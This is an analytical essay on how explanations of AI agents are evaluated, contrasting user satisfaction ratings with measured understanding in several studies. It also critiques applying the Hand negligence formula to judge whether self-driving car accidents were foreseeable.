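Users rate their agreement with the scale's eight statements from 1 to 5. The statements cover, for example, whether they understand how the software works, whether the explanation has enough detail and seems complete, whether it is useful to their goals, and whether it lets them judge when to trust the software. *Explaining AI Without Code*, a 2026 user study, still used all eight.

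Hoffman and colleagues define satisfaction as how far users feel that they understand the system, and they say actual understanding needs separate tests. A high satisfaction score therefore shows only that users feel they understand. They hypothesize that satisfying explanations help people form a better picture of the system, which then helps them use it well. But a passenger who is told that a car braked to let a pedestrian cross could honestly give the explanation top marks on every statement in the satisfaction scale, even if the car had only learned to brake for painted stripes.

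The evidence for the scale is modest. Hoffman and colleagues asked 35 people at a meeting of explainable-AI researchers whether each statement was essential, useful or unnecessary for measuring satisfaction, and kept the eight that most rated essential or useful. They then asked eight students and junior researchers to rate good and bad explanations of cruise control, hurricane forecasts and phone navigation. The good explanations averaged 42.75 points and the bad ones 30.00. The difference was large but, with so few people, not quite statistically significant (p < 0.08). Eight five-point statements can give at most 40 points, so the volunteers evidently used a different version of the scale. The bad explanations were sparse and included irrelevant details and some false statements, and the result does not show which of these faults the volunteers noticed.

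Asking people to rate more qualities of an explanation adds little, perhaps because the ratings all reflect one overall impression. When Gyevnar and colleagues had people rate explanations of driving, the ratings for "satisfying", "complete" and "sufficient detail" were so closely correlated (above 0.8 for each pair) that the researchers merged them into one score. *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (2025) likewise found that satisfaction rose with ratings of feasibility, consistency, completeness and trust.

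### Four explanations of Ms. Pacman

In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, Towers, Du and colleagues collected ratings from the same people whose accuracy they measured. They trained four agents to play the Atari game *Ms. Pacman*, in which the player's character eats dots in a maze while ghosts chase it. Eating an energy pill turns the ghosts blue for a while, which lets the character eat them. One agent was rewarded for eating dots, another for eating energy pills and blue ghosts, and a third for every moment it stayed alive. The fourth was penalized for every moment it stayed alive, so its goal was to die quickly.

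The 100 participants saw a moment from a game with an explanation of the agent's behaviour, and picked the agent's goal from the four. Someone who guessed at random would be right 25% of the time. There were four types of explanation:

- a video of what the agent did at a similar moment during its training
- a forecast, in words and a chart, of the rewards the agent expected over the next 40 steps
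- a sentence describing the agent's next action
- a saliency map of the influences on the agent's next action

Each participant answered four questions about each type of explanation, which gave 400 answers per type, and stated their confidence in every answer. After each set of four, they rated that type from 1 to 5.

| Explanation | Correct goal | Rated understanding | Rated ease of identifying the goal | Correct when "very confident" |
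|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video | 53.0% | 3.56 | 3.23 | 60.3% of 58 answers |
| Reward forecast | 34.9% | 3.01 | 2.61 | 35.5% of 31 answers |
| Next action | 28.7% | 3.50 | 3.06 | 20.8% of 48 answers |
| Saliency map | 22.5% | 3.23 | 2.72 | 24.4% of 45 answers |

Participants felt they understood the videos and the next-action sentences almost equally well (3.56 and 3.50), but they identified the goal nearly twice as often with the videos. They rated the reward forecasts lowest, although these produced the second-highest accuracy. A developer who chose by ratings would correctly pick the videos first, but would then rank next-action sentences and saliency maps above reward forecasts, even though participants did little better than guessing with the sentences or the maps.

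Confidence was just as misleading for the next-action sentences. Participants were confident or very confident in 220 of their 400 answers, but only about 28% of those were right. It is safer to conclude that confidence was unrelated to accuracy. Towers and colleagues describe accuracy as falling as confidence rose, but the 20.8% for "very confident" answers is only 10 correct out of 48, when guessing would give 12. With the videos, accuracy rose steadily with confidence, from 31% for unconfident answers to 60% for very confident ones, apart from five answers marked "very unconfident". People can apparently judge their own answers when the explanation gives them useful information.

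The accuracy figures also need some care. The reward forecasts did well mainly because only the agent that was trying to die expected negative rewards, so participants could identify its goal from the minus sign. They identified that goal 50.5% of the time and the other three about 30% of the time. The videos had the highest accuracy, but they are hardly explanations in the usual sense, because they show more of the agent's behaviour and leave viewers to work out its purpose. Even with the videos, when the agent's goal was to eat dots, slightly more people chose energy pills and ghosts than dots (46 answers against 41). With the saliency maps, the most common answer was wrong for all four goals, probably because people and the network rely on different things on the screen.

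Towers and colleagues acknowledge several weaknesses. Four questions per explanation type are very few for judging an individual participant. They tested comprehension at the start but included no attention checks later, and some participants found the instructions or the explanations confusing. The agents sometimes pursued their goals poorly, which may have made those goals harder to recognise. The study also had no group without explanations. These weaknesses don't explain why ratings and accuracy ranked the four explanation types differently, since the same people supplied both.

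### Explanations that carry no information

A placebic explanation looks like a reason but gives the listener no new information. The name comes from a 1978 study by Langer, Blank and Chanowitz, who found that people accepted an uninformative excuse if the inconvenience to them was small. Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Beyond Satisfaction*, used such explanations to test whether satisfaction ratings differ between real explanations and empty ones. Their earlier study made a similar comparison using chess, but participants' skill varied widely, so this time they chose a task that almost nobody knew, deciding when people should start claiming US Social Security retirement benefits.

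Someone who claims later gets larger monthly payments but for fewer years, and the best age also depends on lifespan, marital status and the size of each spouse's benefit. An online calculator supplied the correct answers, so participants were in effect learning to predict its answers. The 189 participants practised on ten cases and saw the best age after each. A third of them also got an informative explanation, such as that this person will live long and should therefore file later to increase the monthly payments. Another third got an uninformative one, such as that filing at 70 produces the most benefits in the long run, and the rest got none. Everyone then did ten new cases without help.

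People who had seen informative explanations missed the best age by 2.52 years on average, compared with 3.05 years after empty explanations and 2.87 years after none. The informative group's error was significantly smaller than the empty group's (p = 0.0025) but not significantly smaller than that of the group with no explanations (p = 0.07). The informative group also earned significantly larger bonuses than both other groups. Empty explanations and no explanations gave the same results to within half a year.

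Users' satisfaction with the agent had almost no correlation with their error in the test (−0.07). Satisfaction ratings for the informative and the empty explanations were also the same to within half a point on a seven-point scale (p = 0.048 for equivalence).

This is good evidence against that particular rating, but the statements behind it were unusually weak. Two of the three were about whether people had enjoyed the agent or working with it, and only one was about the explanations. The informative explanations scored somewhat higher on another set of statements, about whether the explanations had helped people understand the cases. The difference was not significant (p = 0.09), but the ratings were not close enough to count as equal either. Ratings of understanding may therefore be a little better than ratings of enjoyment for detecting an empty explanation.

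Participants with lower error also tended to rate the explanations as more helpful, with a correlation of −0.32 between rating and error. Shymanski and colleagues conclude that people felt more satisfied when they did well, whatever explanation they had seen. The design makes that very likely, because participants saw their error and bonus after every test answer, before they filled in the survey, and a good bonus gave them a reason to think well of the explanations.

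Other experiments with empty explanations have had mixed results. Shymanski and colleagues cite one in which empty explanations increased trust in a recommendation system as much as real ones did. In another experiment they cite, people who saw meaningful highlights on pictures differed clearly in confidence from people who saw meaningless ones. Users sometimes notice that an explanation is empty, perhaps more easily when they can compare it with a picture.

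### Better understanding without higher ratings

People can also learn more from one explanation than from another but like it less. *GANterfactual-RL* (Huber, Demmler and colleagues, 2023) studied counterfactual pictures, which are game scenes edited to show when an agent would act differently. For example, an agent in *Ms. Pacman* avoids the shortest path to a pill. In the edited scene, without one of the ghosts, the agent takes that path, which suggests that it was avoiding the ghost.

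The researchers trained three agents, which valued blue ghosts, energy pills and staying alive. For each agent, participants saw five scenes with the agent's actions and chose the objects that mattered most to it. One group saw only the scenes, another also saw counterfactual pictures made by an older method, CSE, and a third saw pictures made by the new GANterfactual method. The groups' average scores, in that order, were 0.80, 1.18 and 1.65 out of 3. The GANterfactual group did significantly better than both others.

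The participants who understood the agents best, those shown GANterfactual pictures, were less satisfied than those who received no explanation. The CSE group was also significantly less satisfied, averaging 3.20 on a five-point version of Hoffman's scale, compared with 3.77 for the group without counterfactuals. Huber and colleagues report only that GANterfactual pictures did not raise satisfaction. But their one-sided test for a rise gave a p-value of 0.996, which means that the ratings were clearly lower, and a test for a fall would have given about 0.004.

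Huber and colleagues suggest that the pictures took effort to interpret, and some participants complained about visual flaws. The group without counterfactuals also had something simpler to rate, since it saw only the original scenes. The extra understanding did not help people choose the right agent for a task, such as scoring points or surviving, perhaps because that also requires knowing which strategy succeeds in the game.

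The ratings also did not indicate whether the pictures were accurate. In separate tests, GANterfactual pictures led the three agents to take the intended action only 46% to 59% of the time, and CSE pictures 20% to 28% of the time. In the other cases, the picture wrongly showed what would have changed the agent's action. Participants could not have known this, because they never saw an agent respond to an edited scene.

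*Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026) is a useful comparison because its explanations should be true by construction. The agents have an explicit belief-desire-intention design, and a program reads the reasons for an action from their goals and plans. A full explanation lists all the reasons. A contrastive explanation answers "why this instead of that?" and keeps only the reasons that separate the two actions. When a robot mixes pancake batter by hand, the full explanation is that it wants to make pancake mix, wants to make pancakes and has no mixer, while the contrastive explanation is only that it has no mixer.

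Participants read about this robot and a search-and-rescue drone, each in three situations. Some got full explanations, some contrastive ones and some none. After quality checks, 104 responses remained. Median trust on a five-point scale was 3.5 for the robot and 3.67 for the drone with contrastive explanations, and 3.33 and 3.5 with none. With full explanations it was 3.0 for one agent and 3.17 for the other (the paper is inconsistent about which is which). Trust was significantly higher with contrastive explanations than with full ones. In two of the six situations, people given full explanations were also significantly less confident that the agent had done the right thing than people given none.

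The full explanations include every reason given in the contrastive ones, so the contrastive group trusted the agents more even though it was told less about them. This finding is useful for designing explanations, but it is not evidence that anybody understood the agents better, because Winikoff asked people whether they understood and did not test them. The study also cannot show whether trust was well placed. Both agents acted sensibly in all six situations, so more trust always counted as better. If the experiment had included a faulty drone, a good explanation would have had to lower trust.

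There are two more reasons to be cautious about the ratings. In two of the situations the drone was delivering supplies, but the full explanation gives its task as guiding a first responder, possibly because of a mistake in turning the program's output into English. People still rated the quality of these explanations about the same as that of the contrastive ones, which did not mention the wrong task, though the groups were small enough that a modest difference could have gone undetected. Winikoff also excluded 27 of the 131 people who had passed the attention checks because their answers to a short and a long measure of trust disagreed by at least two points out of ten. If a fifth of attentive participants cannot report their trust consistently, small differences in such ratings mean little.

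Winikoff suggests extending the method to opaque agents by using policy graphs to attribute beliefs and intentions to them. The stated reasons would then be hypotheses about the agent, some of them false. Users' answers to the same questionnaire could not show whether an explanation gave the agent's actual reasons or only hypotheses about them.

### The appeal of a purpose

User ratings are an especially risky way to judge telic explanations, because people like explanations that give a purpose. In the driving study by Gyevnar and colleagues, an apparent purpose was the best predictor of both an explanation's quality rating and how far people felt it let them judge when to trust the car. This held even for explanations whose writers had been asked about something else, such as what influenced the car or what would have changed its behaviour.

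Raters gave higher quality scores to explanations they judged to be more about purpose. But asking people to explain why the car acted "to reach its goal" did not produce better-rated explanations than asking what influenced it. Both did slightly better than asking what would have changed its behaviour. The same raters judged both purpose and quality, so someone who liked an explanation may have scored it highly on everything, including purpose.

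The preference also seems to depend on what people already know. Gyevnar and colleagues did not tell the raters where the car was going, so an explanation that mentioned a goal told them something new. Winikoff's participants already knew that the robot was making pancakes, and they trusted the agents more with contrastive explanations, which left out the agent's goals. Earlier studies that Gyevnar and colleagues cite found that people prefer to hear what would have changed the result when a program is very simple, such as one that decides whether a driver is over the alcohol limit. The preferred explanations also helped them predict what the program would do.

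Gyevnar and colleagues leave open whether explaining a self-driving car's actions by their purpose helps people predict what the car will do. People like such explanations either way, so it is more important to check stated intentions than other kinds of explanation. People may find a wrong list of influential inputs odd or unhelpful, but a plausible purpose gives them no reason to ask further questions. A wrong purpose also has wider consequences, because people will apply it to situations they have not seen. A developer who keeps the explanations users rate highest will tend to collect statements of purpose, whether or not anyone has compared them with the agent's behaviour.

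Gyevnar and colleagues point out that companies could exploit this. After an accident, a manufacturer might describe the car's behaviour in human terms, as something the car wanted or decided, to draw attention away from the people who designed it. The same wording can mislead users unintentionally if it makes them imagine a human driver with human common sense.

### Why ratings and accuracy diverge

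Part of the gap comes from fluency, or how easily people can take something in. A sentence such as "the agent will go left" is easy to read, but it is consistent with all four goals in *Ms. Pacman*. A chart of expected rewards contains more of the relevant information, but readers need to know what a reward is and how agents learn from it. *A Multidisciplinary Survey and Framework for Design and Evaluation of Explainable AI* (2018) describes an experiment in which more complex explanations lowered satisfaction. In the driving study, however, longer explanations got higher ratings, perhaps because the short ones were often careless. People seem to want an explanation that looks thorough and is easy to follow, and a false explanation can meet both conditions.

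Familiarity also affects how convincing an explanation is. When *Ms. Pacman* players saw only the next action, they chose "survive" or "eat dots" in 255 of 400 answers, although each of the four goals was correct equally often. Towers and colleagues suspect that people preferred to believe in these two goals, which a human player would have, and chose the self-destructive goal less often because it made no sense to them. An explanation that fits such expectations will feel convincing, but the people who most need an explanation are those whose expectations about the agent are wrong.

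People also tend to overestimate how well they understand how things work, which psychologists call the illusion of explanatory depth. Shymanski and colleagues describe an experiment by Chromik and others in which users of an explainable system, especially those without expertise, rated their own understanding highly after seeing explanations of a few individual decisions. Their ratings fell after they took a test of that understanding. Most questionnaires include no such test, so a passenger who is told why a car braked can report understanding without having to predict what the car will do next.

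An easy improvement would be to ask for satisfaction ratings after a prediction test. Trying to predict the agent could show participants the gaps in their understanding, and withholding their scores would keep the ratings from simply reflecting how well they had done. This would remove some of the unwarranted confidence, though the ratings still would not measure whether an explanation is true.

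### The case for ratings

An accurate explanation is useless if people ignore it or switch it off. People ran out of time in the tank-game study, and a driver has even less time to study a chart. User ratings can reveal that an explanation is too long, too technical or irrelevant to what people want to know, faults that a fidelity score would not detect. For example, in some situations people preferred no explanation to Winikoff's full ones. Ratings at least involve the people who have to use the explanations, which much research on agents does not. Towers and colleagues cite a survey of 74 papers on explainable reinforcement learning in which only 16 included a user study.

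Ratings and performance sometimes agree. Gajcin and Dusparic (2023) compared RACCER, their new method for choosing counterfactual explanations, with GANterfactual. RACCER looks for situations that the agent could reach in a few likely steps and in which it would reliably act differently. The agents moved around a small grid and had to shoot a dragon, sometimes cutting through trees or walls to get a clear shot. After studying ten explained situations for each agent, participants predicted its actions in ten new ones without explanations.

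People who had seen RACCER's explanations predicted the agent's behaviour correctly 76.2% of the time, compared with 70.9% for the GANterfactual group (p = 0.02). They also rated the explanations as significantly more useful, detailed and complete. In this case, the ratings alone would have been enough to identify the better method for predicting the agent.

The agreement was partial, though. Participants also chose which of two agents would suit someone who wanted to save costs, and which would suit someone who wanted to finish quickly. The RACCER group chose correctly 53.2% of the time and the GANterfactual group 58.6%. This difference could easily be due to chance, and both figures are close to the 50% expected from guessing. Ratings for trustworthiness and reliability did not differ significantly between the methods. Gajcin and Dusparic had no group without explanations, so it is unclear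 how much either method helped.

The choice of raters may also matter. Shymanski and colleagues cite evidence that ratings are more informative when they come from experts in the task, who can compare an explanation with what they already know. An experienced driver may notice that an explanation of braking makes no sense on an icy road. But knowing how to drive doesn't help the driver tell whether a good reason for braking was the one the program acted on.

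Satisfaction ratings are most useful alongside a test of accuracy. If people predict an agent well but dislike the explanation, as with Huber's pictures, developers can keep the content and improve the presentation. When people like an explanation but cannot use it, as with the next-action sentences in *Ms. Pacman*, developers need to change the content. Users are unlikely to report this second problem.

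## Calculating whether a harm was foreseeable

After an accident, a court has to decide whether a reasonable person or company would have anticipated the harm, and users' ratings of a car's explanations are of little use for that. Kraus and colleagues propose calculating whether the harm was foreseeable with the Hand formula, a rule from American negligence law.

### The Hand formula

The rule comes from Hand's opinion in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947). In January 1944, the *Anna C*, a barge carrying flour, was moored at a Manhattan pier with five other barges outside it. Two men from a tug adjusted the mooring lines, and soon afterwards all six barges broke loose. The *Anna C* drifted against a tanker, whose propeller made a hole in the barge's hull, and sank. Two tugs with pumps could have kept it afloat, but nobody knew it was leaking. The bargee, whose job was to look after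 the barge, had gone ashore 21 hours before it broke loose and later made up a story to explain his absence.

Was it careless of the barge's owner to leave her unattended? Judge Learned Hand found no general rule in the earlier cases, so he proposed that the answer depends on three variables: the probability P that the barge will break away, the gravity L of the resulting injury, and the burden B of adequate precautions. The owner is liable if

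B < P × L

Suppose that keeping a man aboard a barge costs $10 a day, and that the barge, if unattended, has a 1% chance per day of causing $5,000 of damage. The expected loss is $50 a day, so the owner should pay for the man. In a quiet harbour where the chance is 0.1%, the expected loss is $5 a day, so the owner does not need to.

Hand used no numbers himself. He reasoned that tugs were constantly moving barges in the wartime harbour and that hurried crews might well be careless, but that a bargee has to go ashore sometimes. He concluded that the owner should have had someone aboard during daylight working hours, and left the owner to bear a third of the damage from the sinking.

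Hand also doubted that anyone could use the formula for exact calculation. As Keating (2015) recounts in *Must the Hand Formula Not Be Named?*, Hand wrote in 1949 that attempts to quantify the factors were "illusory" and at most helped draw attention to the factor that might decide the case. In an earlier opinion, he said that judging due care involves a choice between "incommensurables", things with no common scale.

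### Turning the formula into a program

Kraus and colleagues developed their method for fully autonomous cars but intend it for any system that makes its decisions without human input. It requires a model of how a reasonable car would behave, which experts build from a library of driving scenarios. The program then calculates three quantities:

- **Burden.** The program finds the actual car's best course of action according to its own policy and rewards, and adds up the reward the car expected. It does the same for the reasonable car. The difference is the cost of the precaution that the actual car did not take.
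- **Probability.** Starting from a chosen moment before the accident, the program works out which states the car could reach and how likely each harmful outcome is.
- **Loss.** The program looks up a price for each outcome in data on insurance payments, court awards or accident costs. It multiplies each price by the probability of that outcome and adds the results.

If the burden is smaller than the expected loss, the program classifies the harm as foreseeable. The ratio between the two is meant to indicate how foreseeable the harm was.

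Kraus and colleagues use a formula because they think explanations alone leave the division of blame to subjective judgement. The formula still depends on such judgement, because experts must choose the scenarios, the starting moment and the prices. But they must state their choices as numbers that the other side can dispute, which is an improvement. The method also still needs explanations, because the car's best course of action may not be clear from a learned policy. Kraus and colleagues suggest using contrastive and counterfactual explanations to reconstruct it.

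### Two accidents

The paper works through two cases. In one, a car is speeding through a quiet neighbourhood when a child follows a ball into the road. In the other, a child does the same on a busy highway, where the car is driving below the speed limit.

| | Neighbourhood | Highway |
|---|---|---|
| Cost the actual car expected | 9,000 | 36,000 |
| Cost of acting reasonably | 37,000 | 1,914,000 |
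| Burden | 28,000 | 1,878,000 |
| Starting moment | 3 seconds before impact | 2 seconds before impact |
| Chance of death | 60% | 45% |
| Chance of serious injury | 25% | 15% |
| Chance of no accident | 15% | 40% |
| Expected loss | 1,162,965 | 868,190 |
| Expected loss ÷ burden | 41.5 | 0.46 |
| Result | Foreseeable | Not foreseeable |

In the neighbourhood, an abrupt stop only wastes some time and makes the ride less comfortable and efficient. On the highway, the vehicle behind would hit the car and might kill its passengers, so the burden is far higher.

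The prices are the National Safety Council's estimates of the average economic cost of a crash: $1,869,000 for a death, $162,000 for a serious injury and $7,100 for a crash without injuries. The expected loss in the neighbourhood is 0.60 × 1,869,000 + 0.25 × 162,000 + 0.15 × 7,100 = 1,162,965. Kraus and colleagues also use $7,100 for "no accident", although avoiding an accident should cost nothing. The error is too small to affect either result in the table.

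Both results seem reasonable, but they are weak evidence for the method. Kraus and colleagues give no data or simulation to support the percentages, and they knew which answers they expected. They acknowledge that there is no ground truth to check the results against. Existing driving datasets have no labels for foreseeability, autonomous vehicles have had few reported accidents, and lawyers and engineers might label the same accident differently.

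### The choice of starting moment

Kraus and colleagues also list the probabilities for other moments before each accident. The table below shows the expected loss recalculated from those probabilities, with the burdens unchanged.

| Time before impact | Neighbourhood: expected loss | Loss ÷ burden | Highway: expected loss | Loss ÷ burden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 seconds | 7,100 | 0.25 | 7,100 | 0.004 |
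| 3 seconds | 1,162,965 | 41.5 | 379,480 | 0.20 |
| 2 seconds | 1,527,600 | 54.6 | 868,190 | 0.46 |
| 1 second | 1,869,000 | 66.8 | 1,869,000 | 0.995 |

Moving the neighbourhood calculation from three seconds before impact to four reverses the verdict. Kraus and colleagues chose three seconds because the car cannot predict the accident at four and cannot avoid it at two. They call the period between these points the "zone of potential" and say that it must be set separately for each car and situation. The rule is sensible, but it gives an advantage to cars that forecast poorly. If a car could not predict the accident until two seconds before impact, there would be no moment when it could both predict and avoid it.

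They point out that precautions usually cost less if the car takes them earlier, so the burden at four seconds should be less than 28,000. But the original verdict holds only if the burden is below 7,100. Once "no accident" is correctly valued at zero, even a one-dollar precaution would fail the test.

The problem is applying the formula to the last few seconds. In the neighbourhood example, the obvious precaution was not to speed, and it had to be taken before the ball appeared. Keating argues that the formula suits repeated conduct that people have time to plan, such as the safety practices of barge owners. Hand, too, judged the owner's arrangements for the working day, not what anyone did as the lines gave way.

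A manufacturer's choice of driving policy fits that description well, and assessing it doesn't require choosing a number of seconds before impact. Suppose that driving more slowly on residential streets costs 20 cents' worth of time per trip and lowers the chance of killing someone by one in five million. At $1,869,000 per death, the precaution prevents about 37 cents of expected harm per trip, which is more than it costs, so it is due.

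### The highway burden

On the highway, the expected loss is below the burden at every moment. Even at one second, when the child's death is certain, the expected loss is 1,869,000 and the burden is 1,878,000. Kraus and colleagues attribute the verdict partly to the lower probability that a child will run onto a highway, but with a burden this high, no probability could change it.

The burden, or cost of acting reasonably, looks too high. At 1,914,000, it is exactly 45,000 more than the price of one death, so it seems to include a passenger's death as a certainty. Kraus and colleagues call injury or death a possibility when they calculate the burden, but treat the passenger's death as certain when they explain the verdict. If the other 45,000 covers everything else, the verdict reverses once the chance of that death falls below about 46%, and the chance is rarely that high in a rear-end collision.

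The calculation also covers only an abrupt stop, but Kraus and colleagues say elsewhere that a reasonable car might slow down when it detects a ball beside the highway. Suppose slowing down costs 60,000 and lowers the chance of the child's death from 45% to 30%. That reduces the expected harm by 0.15 × 1,869,000, or about 280,000, so the car should have slowed down even if stopping abruptly would have been wrong.

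### Rewards and dollars

The burden is in units of the car's reward, while the loss is in dollars. Multiplying all the rewards by the same positive number does not change which actions are best, so developers can choose any scale without changing how the car drives. If the neighbourhood car's developers had used numbers 50 times as large, the burden would be 1,400,000 and the child's death would count as unforeseeable. If the highway car's numbers were a third as large, its burden would be 626,000 and the death in that case would count as foreseeable.

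Kraus and colleagues recognise that the quantities need a common scale and suggest linking the price of losses to the reward structure. Somebody would then have to decide how many dollars a minute's delay or a jolt to the passengers is worth. Their examples also use the absolute value of the difference in reward, so even a precaution that saved money would count as a burden.

The calculation also requires choosing how to price injuries. According to the National Safety Council's *Guide to Calculating Costs*, economic costs measure money spent and income lost. For cost-benefit analysis, the Council's *Costs of Motor-Vehicle Injuries* recommends "comprehensive" costs, which also include the value of lost quality of life. For 2024, these were $14,393,000 for a death, $1,167,000 for a disabling injury and $19,000 where no injury was observed.

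With these prices, the expected loss on the highway rises to about 6.66 million, more than three times the burden, so the death becomes foreseeable. But the burden apparently includes a passenger's death at the old price. Updating that price too raises the burden to about 14.4 million, which makes the death on the highway unforeseeable again. The choice of price matters most when a life is weighed against only time or comfort, the kind of comparison Hand thought no calculation could settle.

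### Foreseeability and due care

The highway result conflicts with the ordinary meaning of "foreseeable". A death is foreseeable if it is certain one second in advance and the car can predict it. The calculation might instead show that the car was right not to stop.

*Foreseeability in Breach, Duty, and Proximate Cause* (Zipursky, 2009) explains that these are separate questions in law. The Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of American law, lists the main factors in deciding whether someone took reasonable care as the "foreseeable likelihood" of harm (P), its "foreseeable severity" (L) and the burden of precautions (B). Foreseeability thus helps to determine P and L before anyone compares them with B.

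Zipursky writes that reasonable foreseeability is an "on/off switch" in the traditional approach. The jury decides whether someone in the defendant's position could have been expected to anticipate the injury. If so, the jury must still decide whether ordinary care required a precaution. The cost of the precaution matters only to the second decision.

The ratio of loss to burden is a poor measure of how foreseeable a harm was. If the burden of stopping in the neighbourhood were 56,000 instead of 28,000, the ratio would halve, but the child would be just as likely to run into the road.

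The label also matters in court. A manufacturer that calls the highway death unforeseeable is saying that nobody could have been expected to anticipate it. If it instead admits that the death was foreseeable but argues that stopping would have been worse, it invites questions about why the car was not driving more slowly or further from the vehicle behind.

The formula addresses only whether the defendant breached a duty. Abungu describes how US courts consider foreseeability when deciding that question, but also when deciding whether the defendant owed a duty at all and whether the breach was closely enough connected to the injury.

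Zipursky discusses a standard example of the last question. A father gives his child a loaded gun, and the child drops it on someone's foot. The father fails Hand's test because keeping the gun away from the child would have taken almost no effort and the risk of a shooting was serious. It was also foreseeable that a child might drop a gun. But under the Restatement's rule he is not liable for the injured foot, because the danger that made his conduct careless was that the child would fire the gun. Comparing B with P × L cannot identify which danger made his conduct careless.

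Even P depends on how one describes the event. Abungu expects injured people to describe the risk in general terms and defendants to point to the particular chain of events. For example, someone stepping into the road is a common hazard on a residential street, but a child chasing a ball past a particular house on a Tuesday afternoon is very unlikely. Someone has to define which outcomes count as the harm before a program can calculate P, and that definition may decide the case.

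Kraus and colleagues defend the formula as one of the main ways courts assess reasonable foreseeability. They cite Keating among others for this, but Keating describes the formula as a test of due care. Their practical reasons are better. They want cars to make legally acceptable decisions, and weighing precautions against expected harm is relevant to that whatever the result is called. They also want a method that accounts for rare but very serious events, which manufacturers' simulation-based ranges can miss.

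Legal scholars disagree about the formula even as a test of care. Zipursky thinks its three factors can help people deliberate but do not capture the meaning of "ordinary care", which is what a reasonably prudent person would do. Keating thinks the formula is too deeply embedded in the law to remove, and values it because it lets courts find that an industry's usual practice is careless. On either view, a calculation like the one Kraus and colleagues propose could be useful evidence of whether a car's developers took enough care. For foreseeability, it would be clearer to report the probability separately, with the description of the harm it refers to.

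### What an explanation would have to supply

"It was keeping to its lane" may correctly describe the neighbourhood car's aim, but it includes none of the numbers needed to calculate foreseeability. A useful explanation would have to include what the car predicted, when it made that prediction and which other actions were available.

Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, propose a related use of a system's own predictions in court. They treat its predictive processing as a stand-in for foresight, its goal-directedness for intent, and its safety features for a standard of care. The evidence is meant to help trace a harm to the choices of the people who built, adapted, deployed or used the system, and they do not claim that the system itself is culpable.

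For the neighbourhood accident, suppose the car's records show that it detected the ball three seconds before impact and estimated a 0.1% chance that continuing would kill someone. Its expected loss from continuing was therefore $1,869, much less than the $28,000 cost of stopping. If the true chance was 60%, the fault lay in the prediction, and engineers should look at how the car learned what tends to follow a ball. If the car had predicted 60% and still continued, the fault would lie in the value it placed on a life compared with a delay. A low prediction would not excuse the manufacturer in either the ordinary or the legal sense, since a reasonable car might have predicted better.

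Each prediction needs a timestamp, because a difference of one second can reverse the result. Kraus and colleagues note that cars' event recorders store different variables at different rates, so the necessary records may not exist. An explanation written after the accident cannot replace missing records unless something recorded at the time confirms it.

Policy graphs can supply only part of this calculation. An observer can use a graph's frequencies to estimate the chance of a collision, but those frequencies are not the car's own predictions. If the car never braked when a ball appeared, its graph cannot show what braking would have achieved.

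The effect of the alternatives is essential, because a precaution is worth only the harm it prevents. Kraus and colleagues calculate the probability of harm along the reasonable car's possible paths, which, read literally, is the risk that remains after the car has taken proper care. The formula instead requires the difference between the risks with and without the precaution.

The method that Cano Córdoba and colleagues use to assess intention already produces the necessary figures, given a model of the environment. In the earlier example, two cars, one on a dry road and one on ice, each had an 80% chance of hitting a pedestrian. The best possible driving would have cut this to 10% on the dry road, but only to 78% on ice. If every collision were fatal, better driving would be worth 0.70 × $1,869,000, or about $1.3 million, on the dry road and about $37,000 on ice. The second car might have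 been going too fast when it reached the ice, so an investigator would have to repeat the calculation from an earlier moment, when slowing down could still have made a difference.

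## Whose foresight sets the standard

A harm is reasonably foreseeable if a reasonable actor would have anticipated it, so anyone who measures foreseeability has to decide who that actor is. Some vehicle engineers expect a manufacturer to anticipate whatever happens often enough in ordinary traffic. Regulators compare the car with a competent human driver. Legal scholars mostly ask what the developer knew or could have found out, and one proposal would use the agent's own predictions as evidence.

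The choice of whose foresight sets the standard can decide a case. Suppose a vehicle cuts in two metres ahead of a self-driving car and the two collide. A gap that small might be too rare in a sample of traffic to count as foreseeable, and a human driver might have had no time to react. But the developer might have simulated hundreds of similar cut-ins, and the car's software might have predicted this one a second in advance.

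### Ranges taken from traffic data

In 2022 the engineering association IEEE published IEEE 2846, a standard on what a self-driving car should assume about other road users. *Extraction of Road Users' Behavior From Realistic Data* (2023) describes these assumptions as limits on movement. For example, a road user's heading h(t) should satisfy h(t) ≤ h_max, where h_max is the largest reasonably foreseeable angle, a number that somebody has to supply.

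Nakamura, Muslim and colleagues (2022), in *Defining Reasonably Foreseeable Parameter Ranges Using Real-World Traffic Data*, get such numbers from recorded traffic. They fit a statistical distribution to the recordings and count behaviour as foreseeable if it falls within the range that covers, for instance, 99% of the distribution.

A percentage of events gives no indication of how often drivers meet the exceptions. De Gelder and Op den Camp (2023), in *A Quantitative Method to Determine What Collisions Are Reasonably Foreseeable and Preventable*, therefore set a limit per hour of driving. They choose the range so that

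E[n] × (1 − P(range)) = ε

E[n] is the expected number of events of a given type per hour, P(range) is the share of those events that fall inside the range, and ε is the hourly rate of exceptions they are willing to call unforeseeable.

The data came from 20 experienced drivers who each drove a 50 km route six times in the same car, for a total of 63 hours. The vehicle ahead slowed down 1,300 times, or 20.6 times an hour. If ε is 0.1 per hour, the range must cover 1 − 0.1/20.6, or 99.5%, of these events. One method of estimating the distribution then gives a limit of 3.01 m/s² for average deceleration, so harder braking by the vehicle ahead would not be reasonably foreseeable.

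The table shows how the limits change with ε and the statistical method. Kernel density estimation smooths all the recorded events into a curve. The extreme-value method fits a curve only to the most extreme tenth of them.

| Limit of what is foreseeable | Method | ε = 0.1 per hour | ε = 0.01 per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardest braking by the vehicle ahead | Kernel density | 3.01 m/s² | 5.41 m/s² |
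| Hardest braking by the vehicle ahead | Extreme value | 2.34 m/s² | 3.36 m/s² |
| Slowest vehicle cutting in, as a share of the car's own speed | Kernel density | 70% | 10% |
| Slowest vehicle cutting in, as a share of the car's own speed | Extreme value | 81% | 42% |
| Smallest gap when a vehicle cuts in | Kernel density | 3.14 m | 0.90 m |

The vehicle that cut in two metres ahead is foreseeable at only one of the two values of ε. The methods are not strictly comparable, because the kernel method limits several features of an event at once. Even so, a vehicle ahead that braked at an average of 6 m/s² would be outside all four braking limits, and de Gelder and Op den Camp allow their own simulated driver to brake at up to 6 m/s².

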